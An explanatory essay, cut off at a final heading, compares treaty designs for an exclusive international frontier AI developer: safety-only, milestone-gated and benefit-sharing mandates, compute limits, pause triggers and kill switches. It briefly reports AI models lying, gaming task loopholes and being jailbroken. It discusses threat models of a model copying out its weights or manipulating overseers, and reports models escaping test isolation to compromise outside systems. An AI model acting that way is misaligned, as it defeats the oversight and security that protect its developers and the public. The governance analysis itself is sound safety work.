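# What an Exclusive International Frontier AI Developer Would Be Charged With: Safety Research, Gated Development or Shared Benefits

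## What is an exclusive international AI developer, and what does its mandate settle?

An exclusive international AI developer is a proposed kind of treaty organisation that would be the only body in the world allowed to develop artificial intelligence (AI) beyond an agreed limit. Member states would support the organisation and forbid everyone else in their territory to cross that limit. No such organisation exists, but researchers and campaigners have published designs for one since 2023. They agree much more about the monopoly than about how the organisation should use it. Some would limit it to studying how to make AI safe. Others want it to build stronger systems, either slowly and under strict conditions or with the aim of spreading the benefits worldwide. The founders would have to choose and write their choice into the treaty as a mandate, which would state the organisation's purpose,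 permitted activities and prohibitions.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Developers train these systems by having computers adjust an enormous set of numbers, called the model's weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used in training, counted in FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation). Alignment means making a system reliably pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do essentially all the economically useful mental work that people do, and superintelligence is AI far beyond the best humans at almost all of it.

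### The MAGIC proposal

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) put the idea most plainly in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Their consortium would be exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collective.

The first feature requires the most enforcement measures. MAGIC would run the world's only advanced AI facility, and its members would outlaw all other training runs above a proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP. Each member state would order cloud-computing companies, which supply almost all AI developers, to block larger runs, and the members would check on one another. In the longer term, they would also have to keep a directory of advanced chips and restrict exports of the chips, their designs and the equipment for making them. Narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, would continue as before.

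Compute is convenient to limit because large stocks of chips are physical and easy to detect, and because more compute has generally meant a more capable model. But researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train, so a model of a given ability needs less compute each year and a fixed limit eventually no longer covers it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the cost of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, partly because chips get cheaper. Hausenloy and colleagues propose lowering the limit over time. The monopoly would then have to cover smaller and smaller training runs to keep the same systems inside it.

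MAGIC would also be safety-focused, secure and collective. "Safety-focused" means that it would look for designs that people can understand and keep within bounds, unlike today's models, which are largely black boxes even to their makers. "Secure" means that it would work at a site cut off from the internet, with background-checked staff who see only their own part of the work. "Collective" means that its treaty would be open to all nations, perhaps with the United States and China as its first champions, and that every member would share in the benefits.

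The MAGIC paper gives two reasons for preferring a monopoly to inspections of each company's models. The first is that a system may improve rapidly during training, so an audit of the finished model comes too late. However, inspectors could work inside the companies during training. The philosopher William MacAskill proposes something close to this in *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The second reason is stronger. Safer designs give up some capability, so in open competition the less safe product wins. Lennart Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes the same problem from the companies' side. Each says that it would like to slow down and spend more on safety, but expects a rival to overtake it if it does. A single project with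 no rivals could choose its own balance between development and safety research.

The MAGIC paper combines the three priorities now proposed for such a developer: safety, gated development and shared benefits. It defines the "core mandate" as building advanced models "as safely as possible", rather than building the most powerful ones as soon as possible. MAGIC could slowly expand its models' capabilities once it had proved models at the existing level safe. Members would receive an equitable share of the results, beginning with scientific discoveries and later, if general-purpose systems proved controllable, including the profits from automating a large part of the economy. A paper from the Future of Life Institute (2024), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, lists a similar set under "Key Mandates": regulation and moratorium, coordinated AGI development, and deployment and benefit distribution.

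The three tasks would conflict early in practice, even though they fit together on paper. Hausenloy and colleagues give an example. Suppose MAGIC's researchers find a way to get the same ability out of a smaller black-box model. That is a safety result, because less of the system is opaque, but anyone who applied the same method to the largest existing models would get a much more capable black box. Publishing the method would fulfil the duty to share results but conflict with the duty of safety. Hausenloy and colleagues recommend that MAGIC vet such research before showing it even to scientists from member countries. That seems right, but it ranks safety above sharing, and a treaty that merely listed all three tasks would leave the ranking to whoever was in charge.

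### What a mandate fixes

Finke points out that founding a global project reduces risk only indirectly. The project would still have to decide when to restrict its own development and when to lift the restrictions. A mandate settles such questions in advance, or at least specifies who will settle them. It has four parts.

The first thing a mandate settles is the developer's purpose. In MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), the project's aim begins "To develop advanced AI for the benefit of all humanity". That purpose makes building the default, so any decision to hold back needs a justification. MAGIC's core mandate instead requires a justification for building.

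The mandate next defines which work is permitted and which is prohibited. It settles whether the staff may train a model stronger than any that exists or only study existing ones, and whether they may build weapons or AI that does AI research. Last, it lists who gets the discoveries, the income, the use of the models and the weights, which are the most dangerous of these to hand over.

Ho and colleagues, a group drawn from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, offer a useful way to take the possible tasks apart. They list eight functions that international bodies might perform for advanced AI. Half of them concern research and its spread:

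- conduct or support AI safety research
- build consensus on opportunities and risks
- develop frontier AI
- distribute and enable access to AI

The rest concern rules:

- set safety norms and standards
- help states to implement the standards
- monitor compliance
- control inputs such as chips, data and models

They then match the functions to institutions. An AI Safety Project would do safety research, while a Frontier AI Collaborative would handle both development and distribution. The Collaborative would be a public-private partnership like Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries. They also match the functions to four goals, and are cautious about developing frontier AI, which they never rate above "maybe" for any goal. They give distributing access a "yes" for spreading beneficial technology.

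Those judgements assume that companies will keep building frontier systems. The Collaborative could buy access from the companies and pass it on, much as Gavi does with vaccines, and the Safety Project could study models on loan from them. If one body has a monopoly, those suppliers disappear. A sole developer charged with distributing systems beyond the limit must first build them. One charged only with safety research has no systems beyond the limit to study unless its mandate lets it build them. Exclusivity therefore ties together functions that Ho and colleagues could keep apart, and the founders have to decide how far the developer may go from research to building to sharing.

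An exclusive developer could have one of three mandates. Under a safety-only mandate, it studies how to make AI safe but does not build systems more capable than those that already exist. Under a gated mandate, it builds more capable systems one step at a time, and may take each step only after meeting a stated safety condition, called a milestone. Under a benefit mandate, it builds advanced AI and distributes access, income or discoveries from it worldwide. These types can overlap, since a developer with a benefit mandate may also accept milestones. They differ in what the organisation exists to deliver, and therefore in what its staff will count as failure.

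Ho and colleagues call for the Collaborative to have a "clear mandate and purpose". It would distribute powerful general-purpose technology widely, and some recipients could do great harm with it. Ho and colleagues think the organisation could apply its controls consistently only if its members understood that risk from the start.

### The main proposals

Besides MAGIC, three designs matter most. *A Narrow Path*, a plan that the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, starts with measures to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. International institutions would then keep the ban stable, and research on powerful AI under human control would come last.

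In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI, sketches a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle-physics laboratory that many countries fund and manage together. He wants a growing coalition of companies and countries to secure the chips and data centres first, then work out safety, then scale AI well past human level, and finally distribute it.

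MacAskill's design, Intelsat for AGI, is named after the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. It would be a US-led project that shares profits and access even with well-behaved non-members. MacAskill calls it a work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

| Proposal | What others may not do | Main charge to the developer | Exclusive? |
|---|---|---|---|
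| MAGIC, from Hausenloy and colleagues | Train above about 10^24 FLOP | Gated: safe designs first, then slow expansion, with benefits for members | Fully |
| *A Narrow Path* | Build superintelligence for 20 years, or run a rival project | Gated, after a long safety phase | Fully |
| "CERN for AI", from Brundage | Nothing at first; perhaps compete at the frontier later | Gated, then benefit | No, it expects to lead |
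| Intelsat for AGI, from Forethought | Train above 10^27 FLOP without the project's approval | Benefit: build AGI, then superintelligence, and share the returns | Nearly |

The last column simplifies some details. In MacAskill's summary, members ban all frontier training outside the project. His draft treaty is looser and lets members train above 10^27 FLOP if the project approves and its overseers can verify that the new model will not meaningfully automate AI research and development. He wants the project to have a monopoly on AI that builds better AI. He also defines AGI strictly, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human experts. (In a companion paper, Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, AGI need only match the most capable humans at cognitive tasks.) The definition matters legally because the draft treaty is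 interim, and its members must replace it within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. If necessary, an expert committee would rule on when AGI had arrived.

Brundage's proposal is further from exclusivity. Competing with his collaboration "may or may not be illegal", depending on how far things have progressed, and a large lead in talent and computing power would protect it. That lead would give it time for safety work, but he concedes that the strength of outside companies and countries may limit how long it could slow down. The collaboration could therefore adopt milestones, but it could not wait at one indefinitely.

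Other proposals meet only half of the definition. Some create a joint developer but do not ban rivals. For example, *blueprint for multinational ai development* (2025) proposes that mid-sized economies pool their computing power to build models that can compete with the leading models. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a partnership between the United States and its allies could carry out frontier training, while states without certified regulation would lose access to advanced chips.

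Other proposals include a ban but no developer. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that a coalition led by the United States and China cap the scale of training and prohibit dangerous research. Such proposals still tend to allow for a developer eventually. According to Finke, the same researchers would make a cautious, globally monitored development project one of the conditions for ending their agreement. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise raises the possibility of exempting one secure, monitored AGI project from a global moratorium.

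The limit can also be based on risk instead of FLOP. Under the *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, states could sort AI by risk and reserve the "very high-risk" tier for an international joint laboratory. Nobody, including the laboratory, may develop AI in the extreme-risk tier above it until sufficient safety measures exist.

### Why exclusivity raises the stakes

Most organisations can have a narrow charter because others are free to take up the work it leaves out. If CERN turns down an instrument, physicists can try to build it somewhere else. But only an exclusive developer may work beyond the limit, so nobody may do any work there that its mandate leaves out.

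If an exclusive developer has a safety-only mandate, AI development stops worldwide at the limit, and the developer serves as a research institute. Under a gated mandate, the milestones bind the whole world, so everyone is held back if a milestone is too strict and exposed to the same mistake if it is too lax. Under a benefit mandate, only the developer's listed recipients can use the most advanced AI.

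MacAskill thinks that designers of such projects, himself included, had overlooked how this affects useful AI. AI that is good at forecasting, policy analysis or finding agreements that rival states could both accept would help people cope with the dangers of other AI capabilities. Systems that are very good at these things may need training runs above the limit. He argues in the Forethought note on differential development that reserving all such runs for the project therefore prohibits the most helpful capabilities along with the most dangerous, unless the project builds them itself. He proposes a narrower monopoly, though he grants that outsiders might be able to modify a permitted model into a forbidden one.

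How much the monopoly restricts everyone else depends on where the limit is set. The limit in the Intelsat for AGI proposal is a thousand times higher than the one in MAGIC. A company that trained a model with 10^26 FLOP would be breaking the law under MAGIC but would not need permission under Intelsat for AGI.

Some prohibitions in a mandate would also be meant to protect the members from the developer itself. Finke warns that a successful global project could become powerful relative to any single member state, which gives states a reason not to create one. MacAskill counts the concentration and abuse of power among the main drawbacks of an international project compared with well-regulated private companies. Under his draft treaty, the members would constrain the AI's goals to prevent it from being loyal to any single country or person.

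## What could it do if it were limited to safety research?

Under a safety-only mandate, the developer would be the only organization in the world permitted to build systems beyond the limit, but it would not build them. None of the main proposals goes quite that far. The proposals that include a monopoly still allow for stronger systems to be built. The body with the purest safety mandate would not have a monopoly.

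### Three proposed research bodies

Ho and colleagues propose an AI Safety Project, modeled on CERN and ITER, the international fusion experiment in France, that would do only safety research. It would have plenty of computing power and engineers, and would recruit leading researchers, including some who do not yet work on safety. The reason for creating it is that safety research is a public good. Everybody gains from it, whoever pays, so companies and states are likely to spend too little on it. Governments would not have to run it. Ho and colleagues want a broad membership later, but they expect the United States, Britain, AI companies and civil society groups to start the Project, because views of the risk differ so much around the world.

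The Project would study models on loan from the leading companies and would not train frontier systems itself. Ho and colleagues rate safety research only a "maybe" for ensuring safe development and use, and they doubt that companies would lend the Project their best models.

*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) gives MAGIC a more explicit safety charge than the original proposal, which Miotti also co-wrote. MAGIC's scientists would study how to control highly capable systems, devise tests that could show a system is safe, build safeguards and quantify the risks. The organization would also set and enforce the compute limits and maintain a "kill switch", a system for quickly stopping a training run or withdrawing a model from use. Governments would run drills every few months, for example by having OpenAI take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

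MAGIC alone could train systems above 10^24 FLOP, but only once its researchers and world leaders had "compelling affirmative evidence" that they could develop powerful systems safely. Miotti and Wasil concede that AI experts do not know how to show this. Until someone finds out, MAGIC would be a safety institute with a right to become a developer, and its members would have to agree later on what counts as compelling.

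*A Narrow Path* is less definite about what its research body, GUARD, may do. The plan's last phase aims at the scientific foundations for "transformative AI under human control", including a science of intelligence, with reliable ways of measuring it, and engineering methods that make AI safe by design. A safety-only mandate would cover all of this work, but not training an AI powerful enough to transform society. The plan's executive summary leaves open whether GUARD may train such an AI or only prepare for it.

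### What the research needs

Between them, these bodies would do five kinds of work, which need different things.

| Work | What the researchers do | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Test models for dangerous abilities and try to make them misbehave | Permission to send a model questions and tasks |
| Interpretability | Work out what a model's internal computations do | The weights and design of a model, though perhaps not the latest one |
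| Training methods | Change a model's behaviour by training it further | The weights, and computing power for the extra training |
| Safer architectures | Design models whose limits people can know in advance | Freedom to train new models, at least up to the existing level |
| Deployment protocols | Plan security, monitoring and responses to accidents | A model in real use |

Ho and colleagues specify what evaluations and interpretability research need. The other entries in the table follow from the nature of the work. Most of the entries are compatible with a ban on stronger systems.

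A monopoly would also make it easier to get access to existing models. Companies hesitate to lend a model because outside researchers could copy its weights, train an imitation on its outputs, or learn enough about its design to rebuild it. In an open market, any of these could erase a company's lead. If a treaty already barred companies from building the next model, they would have less of a lead to protect, and the members could order them to hand over the existing ones. The models could still be stolen, but preventing that would be the developer's responsibility.

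Research on safer architectures is harder to reconcile with the ban. Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to start from the largest current models and work towards new designs that match their abilities and are provably safe. One candidate they mention, "cognitive emulation", would mimic human-like thought processes so that people could predict the system's limits. Another, the "Open Agency" model, would separate the part of a system that represents the world from the parts that plan and act. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there is little empirical evidence for such designs, and somebody would have to train them to find out whether they work.

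That makes the mandate hard to word. Staff can obey a rule against building anything more capable than existing models only if they know how capable a model will be before they train it. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can confidently predict this, so they limit compute instead. But a compute limit is a poor control on people who invent new architectures, since a new architecture can change how capable a model is for a given amount of compute. The institute could stay under its limit and still accidentally produce the strongest model in the world. A workable safety-only treaty would therefore need checks during training as well. Scher and colleagues include something similar in their own draft, which lets officials pause any run that shows worrying abilities.

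### Whether existing models are enough

Safety research may go best close to AI development, which Ho and colleagues raise as a reason to doubt their own Project. Researchers who work beside the people training a model understand the process better, and the developer can consult them about safety when needed. Ho and colleagues suggest dual appointments, so that company researchers could join the Project without leaving their companies.

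A worldwide monopoly would weaken this argument. The AI Safety Project's researchers could fall behind because the rest of the industry would keep developing AI. If development stopped everywhere, the institute wouldn't have to keep up with anyone. It would have access to the strongest existing models and could recruit many of the people who had trained them.

The remaining worry is that researchers cannot observe the most important failures in existing models. Scher and colleagues expect much harder alignment problems to appear only in highly capable models, when humanity could not recover from a failure. If a model is too weak to escape its developers' control, testing it cannot reveal whether it would try once it could succeed. Hausenloy and colleagues also quote the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as saying that developers must deploy a model to a million people before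 they discover some of its abilities.

Building stronger models in order to study them makes sense for the institute only if there is a range of capability in which models are strong enough to show new problems but weak enough for people to contain. If the worst problems appear only where failure is irreversible, building a model that shows them could cause the accident the research was supposed to prevent. Supporters of a gated mandate have to believe that this range exists. Supporters of a strict safety-only mandate may doubt that it does, or doubt that anyone could tell when a model was about to leave it.

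They can also point to problems that, according to Scher and colleagues, developers have not solved in the models they already sell. Users can easily craft inputs that get round a model's restrictions. Models exploit loopholes in the tasks they are given, and they lie to users despite their developers' best efforts. Scher and colleagues regard these problems as far easier than aligning a superintelligence. An institute that had only existing models would have years of work, and failure to fix these problems would be a strong reason not to build more advanced models.

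Researchers could also use weaker models to learn which training methods work. For example, the institute could train a model to stop exploiting loopholes in programming tasks and, if its scores on those tasks improved, test it on a different kind of task. If it exploited loopholes there as often as before, the researchers would know that the method had failed despite the better scores.

A safety-only institute could run such an experiment without any new frontier system. The result would show only whether training carries over from one situation to another, not whether a method carries over from a weaker model to a much stronger one, which the institute's members would eventually need to know. Unlike a company that develops models, the institute would have no next model on which to try what it learned from an old one.

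A model's behaviour emerges from automated training rather than from code that engineers write by hand. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can therefore be sure how a model will behave in situations unlike those in its training.

If training may not carry over between contexts in the same model, it may not carry over to a model with new abilities either. Under a safety-only mandate, research confined to weaker models might therefore produce methods that work only on those models. But the same uncertainty exists for current models, so researchers can study it without stronger ones.

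The institute could partly make up for having no next model. Its researchers could develop a method on weak models, predict how well it would work on the strongest existing one, and then check. By repeating this across models that differ widely in ability, they would learn which methods keep working as capability increases and how accurate their predictions are. They would then have a record of predictions and results to judge by, which no one has now, though they still could not rule out a sudden change just beyond the range they had tested.

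Stronger systems could also do the research themselves. A since-disbanded OpenAI team aimed to automate alignment research, and Anthropic's alignment scientists have made it a key focus. Under a safety-only mandate, the institute could use only the AI systems that existed when development stopped. Scher and colleagues do not think this limit would give up much that anyone should rely on. They argue that early AGI systems may not solve alignment quickly, and that more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. The early systems would also have to be either aligned already or useful despite being misaligned, and Scher and colleagues consider both unlikely. Their argument is brief, and they grant that automating the research might work if companies were far more cautious than they are today.

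*A Narrow Path* could restrict even the use of existing AI in safety research, because one of its safety conditions forbids AIs from improving other AIs. A clarification posted in an online discussion of the paper limits the rule to "found systems", which are produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written as code by people. A reader pointed out that this seems to cover nearly all useful AI today, including ChatGPT. If the rule applied to GUARD, its staff might be unable to use one language model to help align another.

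### Safety findings that raise capability

The original MAGIC proposal's method for getting the same ability out of a smaller black box is the clearest example of a safety result that is also a capability result. In more conventional work, training a model to follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, and researchers who understand what a network is doing may see how to train it more cheaply.

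A compute limit makes a leak of this kind more serious. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 7.2. If a safety method brought a gain of the same size, anyone training legally at 10^24 FLOP could build a model that would previously have taken 7.2 × 10^24. To restore the original restriction, the members would have to lower the limit to about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP and enforce it against many more people.

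So the institute could not publish everything. For the AI Safety Project, Ho and colleagues suggest that safety findings should be public, while the members own or cheaply license any innovation with commercial value, as at CERN. This works when each finding fits only one category, but the smaller black box is both a safety finding and an innovation with commercial value.

Hausenloy and colleagues do not say who would vet such findings. MAGIC's own staff would understand the work best, but they would be judging their own results. A member state that saw nothing could not tell whether MAGIC was withholding a dangerous finding or an advantageous one.

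Scher and colleagues offer an alternative in their draft agreement, which creates a Research Controls division with a representative from every member. The division sorts sensitive research into "Controlled" work, which may continue under monitoring, and "Banned" work, which nobody may do, fund, teach or publish. In an emergency, the head of the agreement's technical body can change the boundaries of restricted research immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both accept it. The procedure is clear, but it was designed to police other people's research. If representatives of every member had to read MAGIC's most sensitive results to classify them, the review itself would spread those results.

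A small panel of cleared reviewers, some of them from outside the institute, seems the better choice. It could tell all members how many findings it had withheld and why, without describing the methods. Withholding findings would still have drawbacks, because secret results get less scrutiny from other scientists and a safety-only institute has no product except its results. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that centralising and suppressing safety research could slow it down, and that a variety of groups would probably make faster progress. They suggest a network of fewer than ten coordinated labs, each free to choose its own scientific direction, though this would make security harder. They also leave room for outside researchers to work on fundamental problems such as interpretability and mathematical proofs that a system will stay within bounds.

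### A halt with no exempt developer

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, would do without an exclusive developer altogether. Their draft agreement of November 2025 sets the same limit for everyone:

- Anyone may train with less than 10^22 FLOP without asking.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods from an approved list.
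- Above 10^24 FLOP, nobody may train a model.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further.

The last rule exists because many models are already over the limit. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 of them in mid-2025, and some have openly available weights that no treaty could recall. People could keep using and studying these models.

A good deal of safety research would be legal. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and about ten weeks to perform 10^23, so a university could run sizeable alignment experiments on existing models. These would be legal as long as they stayed under the limit and officials did not classify the method as one that raises capability. Officials may also authorise exceptions for safety evaluations and other activities they consider safe, including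 training runs above the main limit of 10^24 FLOP, though either the United States or China could veto them.

Research on safer architectures would be harder to pursue. The draft restricts new training methods for general-purpose AI if they would significantly raise capability or greatly reduce the computation needed. MAGIC's smaller black box would very likely fall under that rule. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is stricter and restricts all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. That could include designs meant to replace black boxes with something people understand. Researchers would need officials' consent to continue such work under monitoring.

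Neither draft creates a large research programme, either. The version on the book's website lets members contribute voluntarily to research on alignment and interpretability. In both drafts, the international body's own research is on better ways to check what chips are doing, so alignment would be left mostly to whoever chose to work on it.

Scher and colleagues reject a joint global project as an alternative to their plan. They argue that nobody, including regulators and international bodies, knows how to align advanced AI. A treaty can remove competitive pressure, but it gives scientists no new knowledge. If a consortium trained a superintelligence it could not control, the support of every government would matter very little. The consortium might not realise it was about to train such a system, because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear.

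Supporters of an exempt body reply that a halt without research has no way to end. Scher and colleagues' own conditions for lifting restrictions support this. They suggest waiting for a strong alignment field with a years-long record of solving problems, and for a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence. Voluntary funding and scattered projects may never produce either. The halt may also become harder to maintain as chips and methods improve. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might one day have to choose between the risk of a secret project and the risk of ending the agreement early, and slow research would make that choice more likely.

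The objection and the reply mostly concern different institutions. The danger that Scher and colleagues describe comes from the exemption, so it applies to MAGIC, which may eventually train beyond the limit. It hardly applies to a strictly safety-only developer, which would be bound by the same limits as everyone else. Creating one would amount to improving the MIRI halt by adding a large, well-funded institute. The institute could still leak findings, but so can scattered researchers.

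The institute could build the alignment field and the long record of solved problems, but it would not fully solve the problem of ending the halt. Agreement that the methods would work on a superintelligence is much harder to reach from experiments on weaker models, especially while nobody can be sure how training carries over to new situations. Unless theory settled the question first, somebody would eventually have to train a stronger system to see whether the methods worked. Under a strictly safety-only mandate, nobody in the world could do that without first changing the treaty.

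## How would capability development gated by safety milestones work?

Unlike a safety-only treaty, a gated mandate gives the developer advance permission to train stronger systems, provided that it meets a safety milestone before each step. The treaty has to define how big a step is, what makes the developer stop and what lets it start again.

### MAGIC's expansion rule

Hausenloy and colleagues propose that MAGIC start from the largest current models, which in 2023 meant models at the level of GPT-4. It would develop equally capable, provably safe designs before slowly building anything more powerful, whereas a company would normally go straight on to train a bigger model. If MAGIC could not prove its models safe, it would stop building and wait for new evidence or breakthroughs.

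The first gate therefore comes before any growth in capability. Most gating schemes accept existing models and require developers to justify the next one. MAGIC would first have to rebuild today's abilities in a safer form, which is a demanding requirement. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that none of the safer designs they mention could compete with a black-box model with more compute. MAGIC might spend years at this stage, doing much the same work as a safety-only institute. But if it succeeded, it could move on to stronger systems without a new treaty.

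The starting point also depends on when the members establish MAGIC. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity capability. If MAGIC began now and had to match the strongest existing models, it would have to reproduce abilities that their own developer considers dangerous. The treaty could set a lower starting level, such as GPT-4's, but MAGIC would then spend its first years rebuilding capabilities that people already have.

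The only limit Hausenloy and colleagues put on the later steps is that they happen "slowly". They do not say how much stronger each model may be than the last. A treaty would need to specify a number, or at least a procedure for choosing one.

### Brundage's four steps

Brundage puts most of his conditions ahead of the scaling. His coalition of companies and countries would work through four steps:

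1. Design and build highly secure chips and data centres.
2. Speed up safety research, and agree on a plan for scaling AI safely.
3. Scale AI well beyond human intelligence while keeping it aligned with human values.
4. Distribute the resulting AI, mostly in weaker versions, around the world.

He also has a shorter version, the "5-4-5 Plan". The first 5 is the highest level of security for model weights in a framework from RAND, an American research organisation. The 4 is the highest level on a scale of AI safety, and the last 5 is the highest level on a scale of AI capability. Brundage wants to reach the top level of security first, then safety, then capability.

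The first step is security, because if the coalition pooled its knowledge of how to build stronger AI before it could protect the results, somebody would probably steal them, and the thief might be reckless. The milestones would not constrain the thief, since they bind only the developer. Brundage would consider this step a success once the world could be very confident that nobody could remove the weights without a highly visible series of decisions involving many people. That standard applies to the project's own leaders as well as to foreign spies.

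Security level 5 is also a demanding condition. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, chip providers and security researchers, are working on a technical roadmap to it. If a treaty made level 5 a strict precondition, the developer could not scale until engineers had designed and built the protection.

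In the safety step, companies would test one another's models, and AI systems would do safety research under human supervision. The companies would also merge their safety policies into one, with agreed milestones and risk thresholds. Brundage wants the public to help decide how much risk is acceptable. He asks, for example, whether people should accept a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe to reach the next tier of capability.

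Once scaling began, the coalition would test its systems rigorously each time compute grew by some factor or capabilities by some amount, neither of which Brundage specifies. He expects progress to speed up then, because the coalition could move computing power from safety research to building stronger models and combine what each company had kept secret. Under MAGIC's rule, by contrast, growth would be slow after the first gate. Brundage calls scaling the most dangerous step if the coalition is careless, though he thinks even a fairly reckless version might be safer than scaling without concerted preparation.

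Under his plan, companies would keep improving their models while the coalition worked on security and safety, and he expects the steps to overlap. An exclusive developer could be stricter. If member states had already banned everyone else from building stronger models, the developer could finish the security and safety work before training one itself, and the world's most capable models would not improve until then.

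### What happens at a gate

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) contains the most detailed design for the gates. Hastings-Woodhouse wrote it for a different case, in which the US government takes direct control of AGI development, and she takes no position on whether it should.

Her system begins with reports from the technical teams to the project's leaders. The teams would report at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter, and also whenever effective compute had grown by a set factor or a model showed an ability on an agreed list. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so it tracks capability more closely than the raw number of operations does. The triggers back one another up, since a model might acquire a listed ability long before the next compute report was due, and a quarterly report might catch a problem that nobody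 had thought to list.

Hastings-Woodhouse wants these reports early because a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the project uses it. Someone could steal the weights while staff are using the model internally. A sufficiently powerful model might copy its own weights to outside computers or manipulate its overseers before its training is finished.

The project would set its thresholds for pausing work well above those for reporting an ability, so a report would not automatically stop the work. It might have to report a model that could help a trained biologist with one stage of making a weapon, and to pause if a model could guide an amateur through the whole process. The second example is from Hastings-Woodhouse, who uses it to illustrate a "limit eval", a test for an ability that would be enough to cause large-scale damage. She notes that many existing tests are for abilities far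 below that level. She also thinks work should pause if there is clear evidence that the science of testing cannot mature in time.

In an emergency, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run at once by sending an order to a single designated colleague. Senior staff would take turns in this role, and whoever was on duty would have no contact with the model, so that it could not persuade them to let the run continue. The person who raised the alarm might have to justify it in writing within an hour, and the board would hear of a credible threat within several more hours. Longer pauses would need more senior approval. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to Toyota's factories, where anyone on the production line can pull a cord to stop it.

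A saboteur could misuse an immediate right to stop work. The project could instead let staff request a pause and have reviewers answer quickly, but that is safe only if the danger develops slowly enough for the reviewers to act. Hastings-Woodhouse regards the immediate right as the more cautious choice, and a short unnecessary pause does seem a minor drawback.

She would also schedule stops at four points in the development of each model:

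- before pre-training, the long main stage of training
- after pre-training, but before the further training that refines the model
- before staff use the model for their own work, such as AI research
- before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power

At each checkpoint, the technical team would present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. The board would have to approve it by a supermajority. If the team could not make the case, the project would not advance, even if nobody had shown that the model was dangerous. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that developers will be able to write watertight safety cases for very advanced models before they are able to train them, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary.

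A checkpoint before pre-training is important because it lets the board reject a plan before there are any weights to guard. If the board rejects a model that has already been trained, the project has to guard the dangerous weights or destroy them.

Her list may need one more stop, before dangerous tests. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity evaluations in 2026 for which the company had reduced its models' safeguards to test their full abilities. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An international developer could add this stop by requiring a new permission, with its own safety case, to remove a safeguard.

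Gates can also depend on the kind of system. The Future of Life Institute (2023) suggested that a national authority should approve a safety plan before anyone trained a model in a tier set at 10^26 FLOP. The Future of Life Institute (2025) later sorted systems by how far they combined autonomy, generality and intelligence. It put OpenAI's o3 model in its second risk tier because o3 could reason at a human level and was very general. Requirements would depend on the tier and could include an approved safety plan before training or a safety case before deployment. Under a gated mandate, this approach would let the developer build a narrow scientific tool with less delay than a general-purpose system trained with the same compute.

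### Adapting the design for an international body

Most of Hastings-Woodhouse's technical rules would work for an international developer. For example, a team could report a doubling of effective compute to an international board as easily as to an American one. The parts that rely on the US government would need replacements.

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's design, the president could order an immediate halt to training. An international developer has no president, so the treaty would have to give someone else that power. If only the organisation's director had it, a member that learned of a danger through its own intelligence service would have to persuade the director first. If every member had it without a time limit, any of them could shut the project down. A reasonable compromise would let any member stop a run for a few days, after which the board would have to extend the pause or end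 it. This follows her principle that starting a pause should be easy and prolonging it should take more authority.

Emergency messages raise a similar problem. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. She would let the National Security Agency run the new version. Other members would hardly trust an American intelligence agency to carry their warnings, and if the United States learned of a crisis hours before China did, the delay could itself cause a crisis. The developer would need a channel that reached every member at the same time.

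She also wants American law to protect whistleblowers better. The treaty would need to protect staff of an international organisation too, including from their home governments. A researcher whose warning delayed a project her government badly wanted might have more to fear from that government than from her employer.

In one respect, an international monopoly would suit the design better than an American project would. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a centralised project could apply a single set of pause thresholds without worrying that the company with the weakest safeguards would win. An American project would remove that worry within the United States, but it would still be competing with other countries. She warns that if tests were inconclusive, it might accept some risk of catastrophe for fear that an adversary would overtake it. A developer that included the main rivals would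 have less reason to fear being overtaken.

### How far apart to put the gates

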